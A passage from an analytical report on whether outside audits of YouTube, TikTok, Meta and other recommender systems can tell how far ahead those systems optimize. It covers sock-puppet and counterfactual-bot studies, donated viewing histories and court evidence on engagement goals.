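It is hard to say how much of these gains came from looking further ahead. Spotify's comparison is the cleanest, because the old and new scores used the same p and differed only in v. Meta's predicted conversions include the immediate one, without the bid, so adding them favors ads that people respond to over ads with high bids. That could raise conversions even at γ = 0, and the live test had no γ = 0 group to check this.

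Kuaishou's live test changed the whole method of setting weights, but Cai and colleagues varied the horizon in a simulation. Raising γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average wait between visits from 2.001 days to 1.961. The full system, with several other improvements, cut it to 1.892. Even the myopic version (γ = 0) had retention as its objective, because it was trained to bring the user back once.

Part of Pinterest's evidence for its same-session rewards is that users came back about 2.7 hours sooner, at the median, after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The engineers describe this evidence as observational, so the longer sessions may not have caused the earlier returns, since keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

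Pinterest's engineers added a penalty for Pins that users open and abandon within a second, and results on the home feed improved overall. Longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. The engineers shortened the threshold to half a second for that group, and in a month-long test the trends in active users were positive for every group. An auditor who had seen the first version might reasonably have inferred that Pinterest was sacrificing less active users' long-term engagement, when it was trying to improve it.

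Matveev and colleagues at VK had no live test of their recommender, so they estimated how much reward it would have earned in the recorded sessions. Compared with a recommender trained on immediate positive responses, its estimated reward was 10% higher by one standard method, 2% higher by another and 0.2% higher by a third. They acknowledge that such estimates can't fully replace live testing.

### What an audit of these systems would find

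In the return-visit audit, some research accounts come back only after seeing a certain kind of item. This audit would probably fail on Spotify's banner. The score depends on the account's taste profile, its current circumstances and the show, and v comes from the habits of past listeners. An account's own rule for returning would matter only if it changed the taste profile. Auditors would see no difference between their two groups and might conclude that a system with a 60-day horizon was myopic.

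Long-horizon optimization in Kuaishou's system would also be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues list inputs that include general statistics on a user's past responses and details of the last three requests, but no record of what the user had seen before each earlier return. So although the learner can change eight weights to suit a type of user, it can't easily respond to one account's habit of returning after a particular video.

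Auditors have one advantage over Spotify's engineers, since the recommendations a system shows are far less noisy than how much people listen afterwards. In the banner test, the choice of method changed the recommendation for many users but had no detectable effect on total listening. However, Spotify knew what the old method would have picked for the same person, while an outsider sees only one of the two picks. Outsiders could instead check whether the banner favors shows that people return to over shows that people only try. They would need an independent source, such as a panel study, for how often people try each show and how often they return to it. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the system simply gives a bonus to shows that people return to.

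### Meta's goals in court

Engineers' papers show little about what senior managers want. Lawsuits over harm to young users have revealed some of this for Meta, which owns Instagram. In February 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a woman identified as Kaley, who claims that Instagram and YouTube were designed to addict minors. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal "milestones" for daily use of Instagram to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. The television station KQ2 reported that the document dated from 2022. In another document, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

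WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* describes a 2020 document on retention, which showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Another document included a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

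Zuckerberg replied that Meta had set goals for time spent in its earlier years, but that he later decided teams should focus on "utility and value" instead. He called time spent a proxy for whether people find the app valuable and for how Instagram was doing against competitors. He said he cared about people having a good experience, not about the next quarter's results, so a long horizon was part of Meta's defense. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg agreed this could be true in general but didn't think it applied here.

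The milestones are good evidence that Meta's managers were looking years ahead when they tracked time spent. It is less clear whether the milestones were targets or forecasts, and we can't tell from them what any ranking model was trained to increase, or over what period. Meta's auction test used a 15-day window, but it covered ads, not Instagram's feed.

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) summarizes their central allegation that the company built endless scrolling, notifications and recommendation algorithms to maximize the time children spent on its apps. Mosseri defended Instagram's safety record on August 25. ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he objected to a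 lawyer's emphasis on how few people used a feature that encourages young users to take breaks.

Meta settled the next day, in the trial's second week. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) says the deal resolved the claims of 47 states, while other outlets put the total at up to $18 billion. The trial ended without a verdict on what Meta's algorithms were built to maximize. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. Regulators can check this limit without knowing what the feed optimizes or how far ahead it optimizes.

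## YouTube: sock puppets, browsing panels and bots that replay real histories

Most outside audits of YouTube test whether its recommendations push people toward political extremes, not what the system optimizes or how far ahead. Google, which owns YouTube, has published the time span over which one part of YouTube's recommender counts rewards, so it is possible to check whether any of these audits could have detected optimization over that span.

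### A reward summed over four to ten hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a *candidate generator*, a model that picks a few promising videos for a user out of millions. YouTube runs many of these. A separate ranking model then scores their candidates and selects which ones appear on the homepage or in the sidebar next to a playing video.

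The engineers trained this generator with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model keeps a running summary, called the user's *state*, of what the user has watched, when and on what device. In each state, it has some probability of recommending each video. After a recommendation, the training program adds up the discounted rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours and makes that video more likely in that state, with an update proportional to the total. The immediate reward reflects activity such as clicks and watch time, and it is zero if the user doesn't click.

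Suppose the reward is minutes watched and γ is close to 1. People watch video A for 10 minutes and then leave. They watch video B for 6 minutes, then watch other videos for another 40 minutes that evening. A myopic system would favor A because it counts only the minutes spent on the video itself, while this one would favor B, for a total of 46 minutes. B would get no credit for also bringing people back the following evening, because the window would have closed.

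The effective horizon may be shorter than the window, because the engineers also discount rewards within it by a factor γ, whose value they don't publish. They say they discount to make the training estimates less noisy, so we can't read γ as a measure of how much Google values later viewing.

The published gains don't show how much the longer window helps either, because they come mainly from correcting a bias in the training data, which older recommenders had generated. In one simulation, ten videos are worth 1 to 10 points, and an older system shows the worst video most often and the best one least often. A learner that ignores this recommends the best video only about 4.5% of the time. With a correction that gives more weight to choices the old system rarely made, the learner recommends the best video every time.

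On the live site, this correction had no detectable effect on watch time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos nearly tripled. A further adjustment to account for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. Training on data from partly randomized recommendations added 0.07%. In every test, the old and new versions used the same reward, so a myopic generator might have gained just as much from the same changes.

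### What "a different state" meant

The public heard about this system in June 2019. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) called it "a kind of long-term addiction machine" and quoted a talk by Minmin Chen, the paper's first author: "We can really lead the users toward a different state." The reporter, Kevin Roose, learned this from the talk rather than by inferring it from YouTube's behavior. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), he found a video of the talk with fewer than a thousand views and asked experts to explain it.

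In *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, Ditum (2019) wrote that the phrase had "a dystopic ring". In reinforcement learning, though, a state is the learner's summary of its situation. Someone who watches their first pottery video moves to a different state because the model's summary of their viewing changes. Chen was probably using the word in this sense, as the paper does.

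The remark still describes a real incentive, because a system that collects rewards over several hours earns more by moving people into states in which they watch more. According to The New York Times, Google's researchers wanted to steer people to different parts of YouTube because the earlier system kept recommending similar videos until viewers got bored. But a YouTube spokesman said reinforcement learning was meant to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias toward popular videos. The paper supports both accounts, since it presents long-term satisfaction as the goal but its live tests mostly measure the correction of bias.

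The newspaper's description is misleading in its use of "long-term". A window of 4 to 10 hours covers roughly an evening, compared with 60 days for Spotify's podcast score, so the generator gets no direct credit for a habit that lasts for months. Other parts of YouTube may optimize over longer periods, and staff may choose between versions by their longer-term results, but the paper gives no evidence of either.

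The timing of the article's main case also makes the new system an unlikely cause. The article follows Caleb Cain, who drifted from liberal views to the far right while watching YouTube and later turned against the movement. By the newspaper's account, his transformation was complete by November 2016. Chen described the new system in February 2019 as YouTube's most successful launch in two years, which suggests that it arrived after Cain had changed. A better candidate is YouTube's decision in March 2012 to give more weight to watch time than to views. The article argues that this helped far-right creators, many of whom already made long videos. The decision changed the system's objective, and it could have had this effect without any change in the planning horizon.

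### What automated viewers were shown

Early studies of radicalization on YouTube disagreed, partly because they recorded different things. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe one of these studies in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, with comments from nearly 6 million users. People who commented on two milder groups of channels, the "alt-lite" and the "intellectual dark web", were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" channels, which promote white nationalism. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones, but not directly from mainstream news.

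Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020) simulated viewers who weren't logged in and found no such push toward radical content. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* that the difference in methods may explain the conflict. Neither method can reveal a planning horizon. Comments show where an audience went, but not whether YouTube sent it there or what the system gained, and a logged-out viewer with no history gives a personalized system very little information to plan with.

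In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues built a viewing history for each of 100,000 sock puppets (automated viewers) by having it watch 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds per video. The puppets then recorded their homepages and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it.

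The homepages matched the puppets' training. The first recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing puppets, and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. Following recommendations hardly changed the slant of the like-minded videos, which moved from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the puppets encountered at least one such channel.

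These results show much of what YouTube recommended, but they can't distinguish a system that optimizes for outcomes hours ahead from a myopic one. Every puppet clicked on the next video whatever it was, so no recommendation could change how long a puppet stayed. In the return-visit audit's terms, all 100,000 puppets were independent accounts, with no dependent group to compare them with. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when someone stops watching and comes back.

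### What real viewers watched

Panel studies record when real people stop watching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used desktop browsing records from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, covering 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of viewing time, but the researchers found no trend toward more extreme videos within a session. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube also tended to visit far-right sites elsewhere, which suggests they were following their own preferences.

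The panel contains 21.4 million video views in 8.6 million sessions, or about 2.5 views per session. The sock-puppet audit's trail of 20 recommendations is therefore much longer than an average session.

Because the panel covers years of real viewing, researchers could look for a jump in session length when Google launched the REINFORCE system. But outsiders had no exact launch date, and Google's own tests found gains of less than 1%. Such a small change would be very hard to separate from everything else that happened on YouTube in those years. The records also show only what people watched, not the recommendations they ignored.

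*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension in the second half of 2020, for a median of 133 days. Each time someone opened a video, the extension saved a copy of the page, including an average of about 18 recommendations. The saved page also showed whether the person subscribed to the video's channel.

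A small group of people with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalized ones. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any of these channels, only 3% watched one of their videos after a recommendation. The researchers treat the 3% figure as a lower bound.

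Data like these could support a weak test of the horizon, although Chen, Nyhan and colleagues didn't attempt one. Researchers could measure how long people watch each kind of video and how long they then stay on YouTube. If two kinds hold viewers equally long but one leads them to stay on YouTube longer afterward, a system with a window of several hours should recommend that kind more often, while myopic optimization wouldn't directly favor it. But people with a free evening may choose different videos from people with ten minutes, so the longer stay might not be an effect of the video. YouTube can also predict clicks and watch time much better than outsiders can, so its ranker may predict different clicks or watch time for two kinds of video that look equally appealing in the panel. With 1,181 people, the comparison would have to use broad categories of video.

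### Bots that replay real histories

Panels can't show what the same person would have watched by following only recommendations, and sock puppets don't reveal what a real person would have chosen without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. A *counterfactual bot* is an automated account that first copies a real person's viewing and then follows a fixed rule, so that its viewing can be compared with what the person went on to watch.

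They started with Nielsen records for 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They drew 24,871 histories, each 120 videos long, from 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 videos. They grouped the histories by political leaning and selected 125 histories for the main experiment: 32 centrist and 93 mostly far-right. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full set, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two.

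For each selected history, four logged-in bots separately watched the same first 60 videos. The accounts therefore gave YouTube the same evidence about their interests. For the next 60 videos, they diverged:

- The control bot watched what the real person had watched next.
- The "up next" bot always took the first recommendation in the sidebar.
- The random sidebar bot picked from the top 30 recommendations there.
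- The random homepage bot picked from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers repeated this about 2.6 times per history, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations. The bots completed 1,304 runs of 120 videos each in early 2023.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control bots did. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. The scale for scoring channels was centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. In the statistical model, the baseline gap between the real person's viewing and the bot's was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 added another 0.002 to 0.003. The gap didn't change as the bots watched more videos.

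In a further analysis, people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession later watched more partisan videos than bots that had the same history and followed recommendations. This suggests that such a burst signals a change in the person's interests, and that YouTube didn't overreact to it. The main result also held for far-left histories, and for bots that subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

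The sock-puppet audit by Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones and found a slight increase in problematic channels. It left open how recommendations compare with what people actually watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues made that comparison and found that people's viewing was more partisan than the recommendations. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines.

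However, the gap between the control bot and the rule-following bot, which the researchers call "user preference", could include long-term effects of YouTube's own recommendations. The control bot replays what a person watched in 2021 and 2022, when YouTube was already recommending videos to them. If months of recommendations had changed that person's tastes, the change would be part of the control bot's list and would count as preference. The experiment measures how recommendations respond to a given history over a further 60 videos, so it can't measure how earlier recommendations helped produce that history.

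The bots' schedule also removed the differences in viewing that a system with a window of several hours would respond to. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, the researchers halved the watch times and the pauses, then capped them at 10 and 20 minutes respectively. A three-day break in a real person's history became a 20-minute pause. Any 4-hour stretch therefore contained several more videos whatever YouTube recommended, so the bots' behavior could not show whether a recommendation would have led a real person to keep watching or to stop for the night.

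### Forgetting time measures memory

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured *forgetting time*, the number of videos an account has to watch after changing its viewing before its recommendations look like those of an account that never had the old interest. Bots copied far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history.

The sidebar looked the same as a centrist's within about 30 videos of the switch, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage's average slant also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. These recommendations faded more slowly for bots with the longer history.

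It would be easy to read a short forgetting time as a sign of a short-sighted system. But, as with the long viewing histories that Douyin and Kuaishou use, it is evidence about memory and not about planning. A simple model shows why. Suppose a ranker estimates someone's interest in far-right videos by averaging over everything they have watched, with each video counting λ (lambda) times as much as the one after it. It then recommends whatever the person is most likely to click on now, so γ = 0. After 30 moderate videos, the far-right videos still make up this share of the average:

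| Weight λ | After 30 far-right videos | After 120 far-right videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 43% | 67% |

With λ = 0.9, the old interest disappears quickly and the length of the history makes no difference, as in the sidebar. With λ = 0.99, the old interest lasts longer, and it fades more slowly when the history is longer, as on the homepage. This myopic ranker can produce both patterns, so neither is evidence about γ.

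A long horizon wouldn't have a predictable effect on how quickly a system stops recommending videos that match a viewer's old interest. If moderate videos led to longer evenings of watching, a system with a long horizon might stop recommending far-right videos at once. But if an occasional far-right video kept a bored viewer from leaving, the system might keep recommending some.

The sidebar probably adapts quickly because it depends mostly on the video that is playing. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found evidence for this with another set of sock puppets. Watching 40 videos on one topic increased the topic's share of an account's homepage but had little effect on the sidebar. They then tried to remove the topic from the homepage, and clicking "Not interested" on recommendations about it worked best, removing 88% of them on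 average. A system can therefore drop an interest because the user told it to, regardless of what it would otherwise have predicted about clicks or later viewing.

Real viewers may also give YouTube information that bots don't, because Google can track people on other websites that use its services. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports a preliminary test with 100 logged-out sock puppets, some of which visited news articles before opening the YouTube homepage. In Chrome, which allowed tracking, recommended videos became slightly more similar to false claims that fact-checkers had identified, with an increase of 0.0134 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1. There was no increase in the Brave browser, which blocks such tracking.

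This effect is small and comes from an early experiment, but it matters for interpreting forgetting time. Someone who gives up far-right videos but still reads far-right websites might see the old recommendations for longer than the bots did. The researchers also plan to measure how long the effect of a website visit lasts, which would be another measure of memory.

### Why political slant is a poor guide to the objective

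Another limitation of all the political audits is that they measure slant, while YouTube's candidate generator is rewarded for clicks and watch time. News of any kind made up only 11% of viewing in the 2016–2019 panel. To learn about the objective from slant, an outsider would need to know how slant affects watch time, and the effect isn't always in the same direction.

The best evidence comes from experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues, who built a video site to resemble YouTube. Their four studies had 8,883 participants. In the first three, each person saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some people got two left-leaning and two right-leaning recommendations each time, while others got three out of four that leaned the same way as the previous video.

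More slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The largest reliable shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average visit lasted 23 minutes, and the researchers don't rule out effects from months or years of exposure.

In one minimum-wage study, slanted recommendations kept moderates on the site 7.3 minutes longer if they had started with a liberal video. In the gun-control study, slanted recommendations reduced viewing by 4.9 minutes among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A system that maximized watch time would therefore give slanted recommendations to the first group and balanced ones to the second. Averaged over both groups, its recommendations would look only mildly slanted, and an auditor might conclude that it made no use of people's politics, even though watch time had determined the whole mix.

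For the same reason, finding no drift toward extremes is weak evidence about the planning horizon. A system that optimizes over several hours does better by recommending extreme videos if they keep people watching all evening, and by avoiding them if they make people close the app. A myopic system would not account for that loss because it comes later, so a long horizon could make recommendations more moderate.

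YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of "borderline" content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues report that the company claimed watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by half. The browser-extension panel and the bot experiments both came after this change. A rule against some videos can remove most of the visible drift toward extremes without changing the reward or its time window for other videos.

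Given Chen's remark about moving people away from familiar content, an outsider could instead check how often YouTube recommends topics that an account has never watched. The result would be ambiguous too, because the correction for bias in the training data also spread candidates beyond the most frequently nominated videos, and it would presumably do that in a myopic system.

### Adapting the bots to a horizon of hours

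Counterfactual bots could still be a good starting point for a test. Two groups of bots could replay the same real histories, with real pauses. One group would then watch for another two hours only after a certain kind of recommendation, while the other would keep the same hours regardless of what it saw. This applies the exclusion restriction from the return-visit audit within a day. A window of 4 to 10 hours allows two to six separate trials per account per day, compared with one for a test of next-day returns.

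Replaying real histories should also make the accounts more convincing than puppets that watch 100 political videos in a row. YouTube's generator takes the time of each viewing as an input, so it could in principle learn that certain videos come before a long evening of viewing and others before a gap. As in the return-visit audit, it would learn this only if enough real users showed the same pattern.

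Even then, the generator supplies only some of the candidates, and the separate ranking model might give no weight to later viewing. If the two groups of bots received the same recommendations, researchers couldn't tell whether the generator hadn't responded to the pattern or the ranker had discarded its candidates. But a difference between the groups would be the first outside evidence that YouTube's recommendations depend on what a viewer is likely to do later that evening.

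## TikTok: donated viewing histories and the European Commission's case

TikTok's main feed, For You, plays one video at a time, and the user swipes to get the next. Unlike the Nielsen records of YouTube viewing, a TikTok viewing history is therefore a nearly complete record of what the app recommended, including videos the user swiped away after a second. TikTok lets users download their histories, and more than a thousand people have given theirs to researchers and journalists.

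### Bots and a leaked formula

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran the first large investigation of the feed, using more than 100 bots. According to the summary in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024), watch time alone was enough to change a bot's feed substantially, and bots that lingered on videos about depression were often shown many more of them. The blog MacSparky reports that after 224 videos and 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what one bot received was about sadness or depression. But the bots never quit, so the experiment couldn't show how a person would have responded to the same feed.

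Later that year, Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal TikTok document in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021). It gave the company's ultimate goal as adding daily users, and named retention and time spent as the two measures to optimize in pursuit of that goal. It also gave a simplified version of the formula that scores each video:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

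Each P is the predicted probability that the user will like, comment on or play the video. E(playtime) is the predicted viewing time. Each V is the value TikTok places on the corresponding response, and the app recommends the videos with the highest scores.

All four predictions concern the user's response to a single video, but the values assigned to those responses can reflect a long horizon. Suppose TikTok expects a user to watch video A for 30 seconds and video B for 24, with a 2% chance of a like for A and 10% for B. If a second of viewing is worth 1 point and a like is worth 50, A wins by 31 points to 29, leaving aside comments and plays. If a like is worth 100, B wins by 34 to 32. The formula would be the same whether TikTok chose 100 because people who like videos tend to come back the following week or because likes please the people who make videos.

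Smith also reported that the document suggested subtracting points for a tag the user had already seen that day, because a user who kept getting the same kind of video would get bored and close the app. Such a penalty lets the risk of losing the user affect the present score without a discount factor. The document therefore shows that TikTok had retention as a goal in 2021, but not how many days or weeks of retention its engineers built into the values.

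### How people donate a history

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) uses 9.2 million video views donated by 347 people, covering July 2020 to February 2022. Donors used their right of access under European data-protection law to request their data in the app's settings, and received a file a few days later. The file lists the web address of each video and the time the user started watching it, along with likes, searches, shares and accounts followed. The researchers' software removed profile details, private messages and device information before the upload. Donors had to share their viewing history but could withhold the rest, and earned $5 to $20 depending on what they shared.

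The file doesn't record how long anyone watched. The researchers estimated this from the time between the start of one video and the start of the next. A long gap probably means the person put the phone down, so they used a statistical model to separate viewing from breaks. The model set the cutoff at 105 seconds. They left out the last video of each session, so their totals are lower bounds. They also had to look up the length and hashtags of nearly 5 million different videos, and found 83% of them. The rest had disappeared or become private.

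Some people tried to get paid twice by sending the same history under another email address. The researchers caught 31 such donations by comparing every pair of files. The system rejected histories shorter than three months. The researchers had aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of donors were in Africa and 32% in North or Central America. Nine in ten donors were 34 or younger.

### More viewing, but no more finished videos

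Zannettou and colleagues lined up the histories by day of use, so that each donor's first recorded day counted as day 1. The averages changed as follows:

| Measure | First day | After 120 days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched per day | 107 | Over 200 |
| Time per day | 29 minutes | Over 50 minutes |
| Videos watched to the end | About 45% | About 45% |
| Videos liked, from accounts not followed | 6% | 12% |
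| Videos liked, from accounts followed | 12% | 18% |
| Accounts followed | 40 | 350 |
| Views of videos from accounts followed | About 10% | About 10% |

The researchers expected people to finish more videos as TikTok learned their tastes, and suggest two reasons why this didn't happen. Predicting whether someone will finish a short video may be hard. Or TikTok may be able to do better but deliberately mix in videos that people will skip, because an uneven supply of good ones keeps them on the app for longer. The researchers compare this to patterns of reward that contribute to addictive gambling.

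Deliberately adding weaker videos would be long-horizon optimization, since TikTok would give up some immediate engagement for more viewing later. But people may also have become pickier. Someone who expects the next video to be good has less reason to finish a mediocre one, so the finishing rate can stay flat while the recommendations improve. Zannettou and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people with limited time may raise their standards.

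The increase in viewing time is also hard to interpret, because every donor was still using TikTok when the researchers recruited them. Suppose 100 people start at 30 minutes a day. Half gradually increase to 50 minutes, while the other half fall to 10 and then quit. Average use didn't rise before the second half quit, but a study that can recruit only the first half will find an increase from 30 minutes to 50. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis with only the donors who had 120 days of data, but this doesn't solve the problem, because those donors hadn't quit either.

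They also excluded days when a donor didn't open the app, so someone who went from using TikTok every day to using it once a week, but for longer each time, would count as a growing user. Those days are the most direct evidence on retention in the files, and the researchers left them for future work.

### The Washington Post's readers

The Washington Post collected a larger set of histories for a study it published in October 2025. Earlier journalism had relied on small samples of users or on sock puppets, according to Online Journalism Awards' description of the project, *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* reports that 1,100 users shared histories covering roughly 15 million videos over six months. These files also lacked viewing times, and they didn't record when someone had tapped "Not interested", according to iPhone in Canada's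 *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

The newspaper tracked how much time 800 American users spent on the app over five months. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours. The increase was widespread among light users. Shellen (2025) quotes the Post as reporting that more than three-quarters of those who had spent about 30 minutes a day were averaging nearly twice that a month later.

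Part of the increase may be a statistical artifact. The Post's chart, which Pasricha (2025) describes, sorts people by how active they were at the start, so anyone with an unusually quiet first week would count as a light user and then return to their normal level. The same effect should have lowered use among heavy users, since some would have had an unusually busy first week, but use in that group held steady. Use therefore probably did rise among these participants.

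Rising use is still weak evidence of a long horizon. A myopic recommender that predicts responses better each week will also keep people watching longer, without giving any weight to next week. To detect planning, researchers would have to find recommendations that do worse now and better later, and they can't do this well without knowing how long people watched each video.

### Which videos does past behavior explain?

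Vombatkere and colleagues tried to find videos that TikTok recommends for reasons other than a user's known interests. They labeled each of the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 donors in the earlier study as either *exploitation*, where TikTok uses the person's known interests, or *exploration*, where it tries something else.

A video counted as exploitation if it had a clear link to the user's past. For example, it might come from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. Links to favorites and followed accounts also counted, however old they were. Every other video counted as exploration.

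Some links arise by chance, since many unrelated videos share a hashtag. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos among users while keeping each video's position, so one person's 300th video was swapped for another's 300th. About 20% of the shuffled videos still counted as exploitation, compared with 31% for bots that behaved at random and a little over 50% for real users. The researchers concluded that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

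A rough calculation narrows this range. Suppose the method catches every personalized video and wrongly labels 20% of the others as personalized. If x is the true personalized share, then x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 37.5%. The true share would be higher if the method misses some personalized videos, which it probably does. For example, if TikTok recommends a pottery video because people with similar histories enjoyed it, the method counts the video as exploration unless it shares a hashtag or creator with something in the user's past.

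The study also compared the quarter of users with the most exploitation to the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of their videos and the second liked 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The researchers concluded that likes and follows drive personalization. But they had also used likes and follows to decide which videos counted as exploitation, so the two groups would probably have differed in this way whatever TikTok did.

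### Exploration can be an investment or a guess

Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok explores either to learn what people like or to keep them coming back with videos outside their known interests. In both cases, it would be accepting a weaker recommendation now for a later benefit. To see how this works, suppose a user finishes 50% of cooking videos, and TikTok doesn't know how they feel about pottery. There is a 20% chance that they love it and would finish 90% of pottery videos, and an 80% chance that they would finish only 20%. The chance that they finish the first one is

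0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

A myopic system therefore sticks with cooking. But suppose one pottery video would reveal which kind of user this is. From then on, TikTok could show the better topic, and the average finishing rate would be

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Trying pottery lowers the expected number of finished videos by 0.16 now and raises it by 0.08 for every later video. This is worthwhile if 0.08 × γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.16, so γ must be above two-thirds, which the rule of thumb converts to a horizon of only three videos. Even if researchers could prove that TikTok explores for the sake of later gains, those gains might make up for the initial loss within a couple of minutes.

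A myopic system can also recommend the pottery video if its estimate for cooking falls. If the user has skipped a few cooking videos, for example, TikTok's estimate for cooking might drop to 30%, making pottery, at 34%, the better immediate choice. A myopic system may also vary the feed because the fifth cooking video in a row may be less appealing than the first. Engineers may also set aside part of the feed to test new uploads or collect training data, which serves the platform in the long run but involves no plan for the viewer.

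The timing of exploration might help separate these explanations. A system that explores only to learn a newcomer's fixed tastes should explore less as it learns them. In the donors' histories, the share of exploitation rose over roughly the first 100 videos, then stayed about level up to the 1,000th. Part of the early rise comes from the method, since the first few videos have little history to match. The later plateau could reflect either a fixed quota for new topics or tastes that keep changing.

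Data exports can also be used to check bot studies. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) reran earlier bot studies with new accounts in early 2025. Bots that liked videos on chosen topics at first received fewer videos on those topics, then many more. The researchers read this as exploration followed by exploitation. They then requested the bots' data from TikTok. The viewing histories matched what the bots had watched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, where the bots had been running. If those likes never reached the recommender, the feed can't have been responding to them, and the change in topics needs another explanation.

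### Sticky subjects

The Post also used its donated histories to study individual topics. Its analysis of nearly 900 American users found that videos about mental health were "stickier" than many others, including those about politics, cats and Taylor Swift (The Inquirer, 2025). After a user watched one, TikTok showed more of them, and they were harder to get rid of. One user said that scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

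An audit by Gong and colleagues (2025), described in Yan and Wu's *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), found that TikTok increasingly recommended similar videos on broad subjects such as food and beauty. For mental health and war, it found no rabbit holes leading to extreme content. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result above, because a feed can keep showing videos about sadness without the videos becoming more extreme.

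Like the forgetting times on YouTube, both results are weak evidence about the horizon. A myopic ranker would also produce sticky topics if people who watch one video about anxiety tend to watch the next.

### Telling TikTok to stop

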